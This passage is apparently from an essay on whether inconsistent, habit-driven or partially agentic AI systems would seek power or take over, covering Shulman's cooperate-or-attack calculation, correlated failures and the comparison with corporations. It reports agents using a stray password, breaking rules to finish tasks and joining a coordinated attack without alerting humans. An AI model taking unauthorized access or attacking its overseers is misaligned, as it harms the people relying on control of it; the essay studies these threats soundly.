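One reply to Gallow is that his analysis mostly concerns single decisions, while dangerous behaviour would involve a series of them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) sets his objection aside for this reason. Suppose an agent has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with raising money. If its desires are random, each plan is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with raising money.

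In an online discussion, Gallow answers that much depends on how the agent makes a series of decisions. It might choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, which reduces the problem to a single decision, or it might decide again at each step. He says he isn't at all confident what agents with random desires would do in a case a critic raised. The disagreement about sequences therefore remains open, and it matters most for systems that make long plans.

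### Habits that respond to incentives

The arguments so far mostly assume that the agent has goals. A learned system might instead act on competing habits triggered by particular situations, as in Turner and Pope's theory of values. It would then have no final goal from which to infer that power is useful.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is less reassuring than it seems. Their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as future AI that surpasses people at virtually every intellectual task. They argue that a system can fall well short of perfect rationality and still respond to instrumental incentives. One reason is that training that only reinforces successful actions can still produce a system that plans, and planning is so useful that AGI would probably do it. Even if such a system acted partly from habit, its planning could lead it to notice that money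 or access would help it achieve its goals. The Sokoban network learned to plan through trial and error, which supports the claim that this kind of training can produce planning.

Their second reply covers systems that can't plan. Training reinforces habits that work, and taking control of useful things often works. They suggest that some people would seize power over others because of such learned habits, without calculating that it would serve their goals.

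Learned habits explain small seizures of power better than large ones. A login agent that earned rewards by using a stray password has learned a habit of taking access that nobody gave it. But developers have presumably never rewarded a system for taking over a country, so that habit could not have formed. To take over a country without planning, a system would need a chain of smaller habits in which each step happened to trigger the next, and a chain of even 20 fairly reliable steps would fail most of the time. The planning reply therefore matters more for the worst outcomes.

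Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung partly concede this. They say systems that don't maximise anything, or whose goals are limited in time and scope, may be less prone to extreme power-seeking, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They also list AI that follows habits instead of planning as a research direction that might reduce the danger.

*Against Instrumental Convergence* goes further, arguing that few agents without utility functions would seek power. It says that most possible minds do nothing useful, and that a mind picked at random from those that can do a given task would probably do only the bare minimum. But developers keep training a program after it meets the minimum, as long as it can score higher, and on long tasks extra persistence often raises the score.

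### Partial agents

Learned systems can fall anywhere between simple reflexes and near-perfect maximisation. AI Impacts argues that the danger depends on two unknowns: how strongly training and markets push systems towards maximisation, and how close to it a system must be to cause a disaster. Grace shows that there is some push towards coherence, but this doesn't establish how strong the push is or how far it must go to be dangerous.

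People want to hand over an objective and have the system work out the strategy, which creates demand for more agentic systems. But if systems close to maximisation tend to do damage, their users will suffer some of it and will want less agentic ones. AI Impacts observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. It expects buyers to settle on a moderate level of agency, though probably a higher one than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people.

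In one of its scenarios, AI systems behave like people trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and make strategic plans, but they don't invent technology to manipulate shoppers' brains, because their designers didn't give them that kind of behaviour. The 2026 incidents suggest a more worrying point on the spectrum, where a system has no lasting ambition but will break rules to finish its job.

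The resources and effort an action requires also limit partial agents. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who wants a good romance. Ruling the universe might help, but it would take so many resources and be so difficult that the idea is laughable. AI goals would be different only if taking over required far less of AI. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that claims about the usefulness of power need an account of what it means to promote a goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarise his view as holding that we should compare an action with its alternatives, and that extreme power generally promotes a goal no more than moderate power does.

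They reply that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" has a natural limit, but more resources always help to "maximise pleasure". They also think that a system far superior to people could disempower them with little effort. Their case depends mainly on this second reply, which applies only to systems much more capable than today's. For a system that people could probably stop, a takeover attempt would still not be worth the risk.

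### Whether a deal would hold

An agent that might lose a fight has a reason to avoid one. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. The agent has to compare what it would get by cooperating with a gamble on winning. If p is its chance of success, it gains by attacking only if

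p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of losing > value of cooperating

Suppose winning is worth 100, losing 0 and cooperating 60. The agent needs more than a 60% chance of winning for fighting to be the better choice. If people can raise the value of cooperating to 95, it needs more than 95%. Shulman therefore suggests building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that leave them little to gain by fighting.

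It's less clear that this would work on a system that doesn't calculate. If an agent gets past obstacles out of habit, an offer of resources may not affect whether it breaks into a server. Training could partly replace the calculation. If attacks in training usually fail and lose reward, the tendency to attack weakens, even though the system never compares 60 with 100. But this caution may not extend to situations that look different from training.

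A system that calculates its odds badly could be more dangerous than an ideal one. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each estimate their chance of a successful attack. The true chance is 30%, so ideal agents that need at least a 60% chance to attack would all cooperate. If the copies' estimates scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 2.3% will be above 60%. About 23 copies then attack, and on average seven succeed. The failed attacks would at least warn people, whereas an ideal agent would give no such warning while it waited for good odds.

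A deal also has to offer the agent something. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks, so they had almost nothing to gain by following the rules. By Shulman's comparison, even a small chance of success would then justify an attack. The incident therefore doesn't show whether the agents were weighing the odds or ignoring them. It does suggest the simple precaution of rewarding an agent for reporting that it can't do a task.

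### Harm without a strategy

A takeover would need many steps that build on each other while people try to stop it, but other harms need much less. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI capability. If they are right, an AI that can't plan well enough to take over could still cause other kinds of catastrophe.

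An AI system's inconsistency gives little protection against deliberate misuse by a patient user, because the user supplies the goal and the persistence. The AI only has to do parts of the work well, and the user can discard its failures. If a model gives usable help with a dangerous request in only 20% of attempts, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about an 89% chance of getting it (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

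Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI more obedient can increase this danger, because a small group in control of an obedient AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. By their argument, unreliability offers some protection, since it would spoil plans that depended on the system for many steps. But a single successful use, such as in an attack with a biological weapon, might be enough for a catastrophe. They note that two early studies found no significant benefit from language models in planning such an attack, while evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2025 found signs that models were becoming useful.

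A system can cause accidents without having a goal, and the size of those accidents depends heavily on whether copies of the system fail together. If 10,000 hospitals use the same model to set drug doses, and each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake on any day, about ten hospitals will have one each day. Staff can investigate those cases while the other hospitals carry on.

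Now suppose the mistake comes from a flaw that all the copies share, such as misreading a new label, and that something triggers it on 0.1% of days. The average is still ten hospitals a day, but now all 10,000 give wrong doses on the same day, about once every three years. Taking the majority answer from several runs removes scattered mistakes, but it wouldn't help here because every run would give the same wrong dose.

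Sohl-Dickstein hoped that the failures of advanced AI would be inconsistent. Inconsistency does keep the damage spread out when mistakes are independent. But a dosing system with no goals of its own that repeats the same error across many patients could harm more people in a day than a scheming system that people caught early.

The third premise is right about one important difference between an accident and a strategic opponent. The dosing model won't hide the evidence, move to another server or find a new way to give the wrong dose after someone corrects it. People can stop an accident once they understand it, but a strategic opponent responds to each attempt to stop it. A lack of strategy therefore makes harm easier to contain, provided that people notice the harm in time and can manage without the system while they fix it. If hospitals have no staff left who can calculate doses, switching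 the model off also does harm.

### Inconsistent people and powerful organisations

People make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, contradict themselves about politics and abandon their diets, yet they dominate the planet. Organisations are often even less consistent, but a large company whose departments have conflicting aims may still build factories in a dozen countries. These examples show that an actor can be powerful without consistent preferences.

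AI Impacts takes the standard argument for AI catastrophe and replaces "AI" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do far more than any individual, so by the same reasoning they should end up in control of the future. They do seek power and cause problems, but people have mostly contained those problems. Anyone who expects AI to turn out differently therefore needs to explain why.

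It also argues that human power comes mainly from society. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took around 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. A single AI somewhat cleverer than a person would therefore be no match for a society. But the same reasoning implies that a large group of mediocre agents could be powerful if they shared what they learned, as the agents on the Hugging Face message board did.

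Organisations manage this by limiting their own inconsistency. They keep records, set budgets, have staff check each other's work and replace managers who change their minds too often. AI agents can do some of this if developers give them shared notes and automatic tests.

The comparison with corporations fails because some of the checks on them don't apply to AI agents. A corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order, resign or call a journalist, but METR found no agent in the July attack that alerted a human. Employees also differ, so they are unlikely to share one blind spot, while copies of a model may all have the same one. And a company needs months to recruit a thousand people, whereas a developer can start a thousand agents almost at once.

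In other ways, AI systems are weaker than corporations. A company owns property, signs contracts and can sue. AI Impacts points out that the income from an AI's work would probably go to its owners, and that people may refuse to give it legal rights or trust it with important jobs. An AI that wanted lasting power would have to get around these limits or persuade people to remove them. Companies may remove some of these limits for ordinary commercial reasons, by giving agents budgets, passwords and authority over other agents. A company that replaced most of its staff with such agents would keep its property and legal rights, but it would lose most of the people who could have refused an order.
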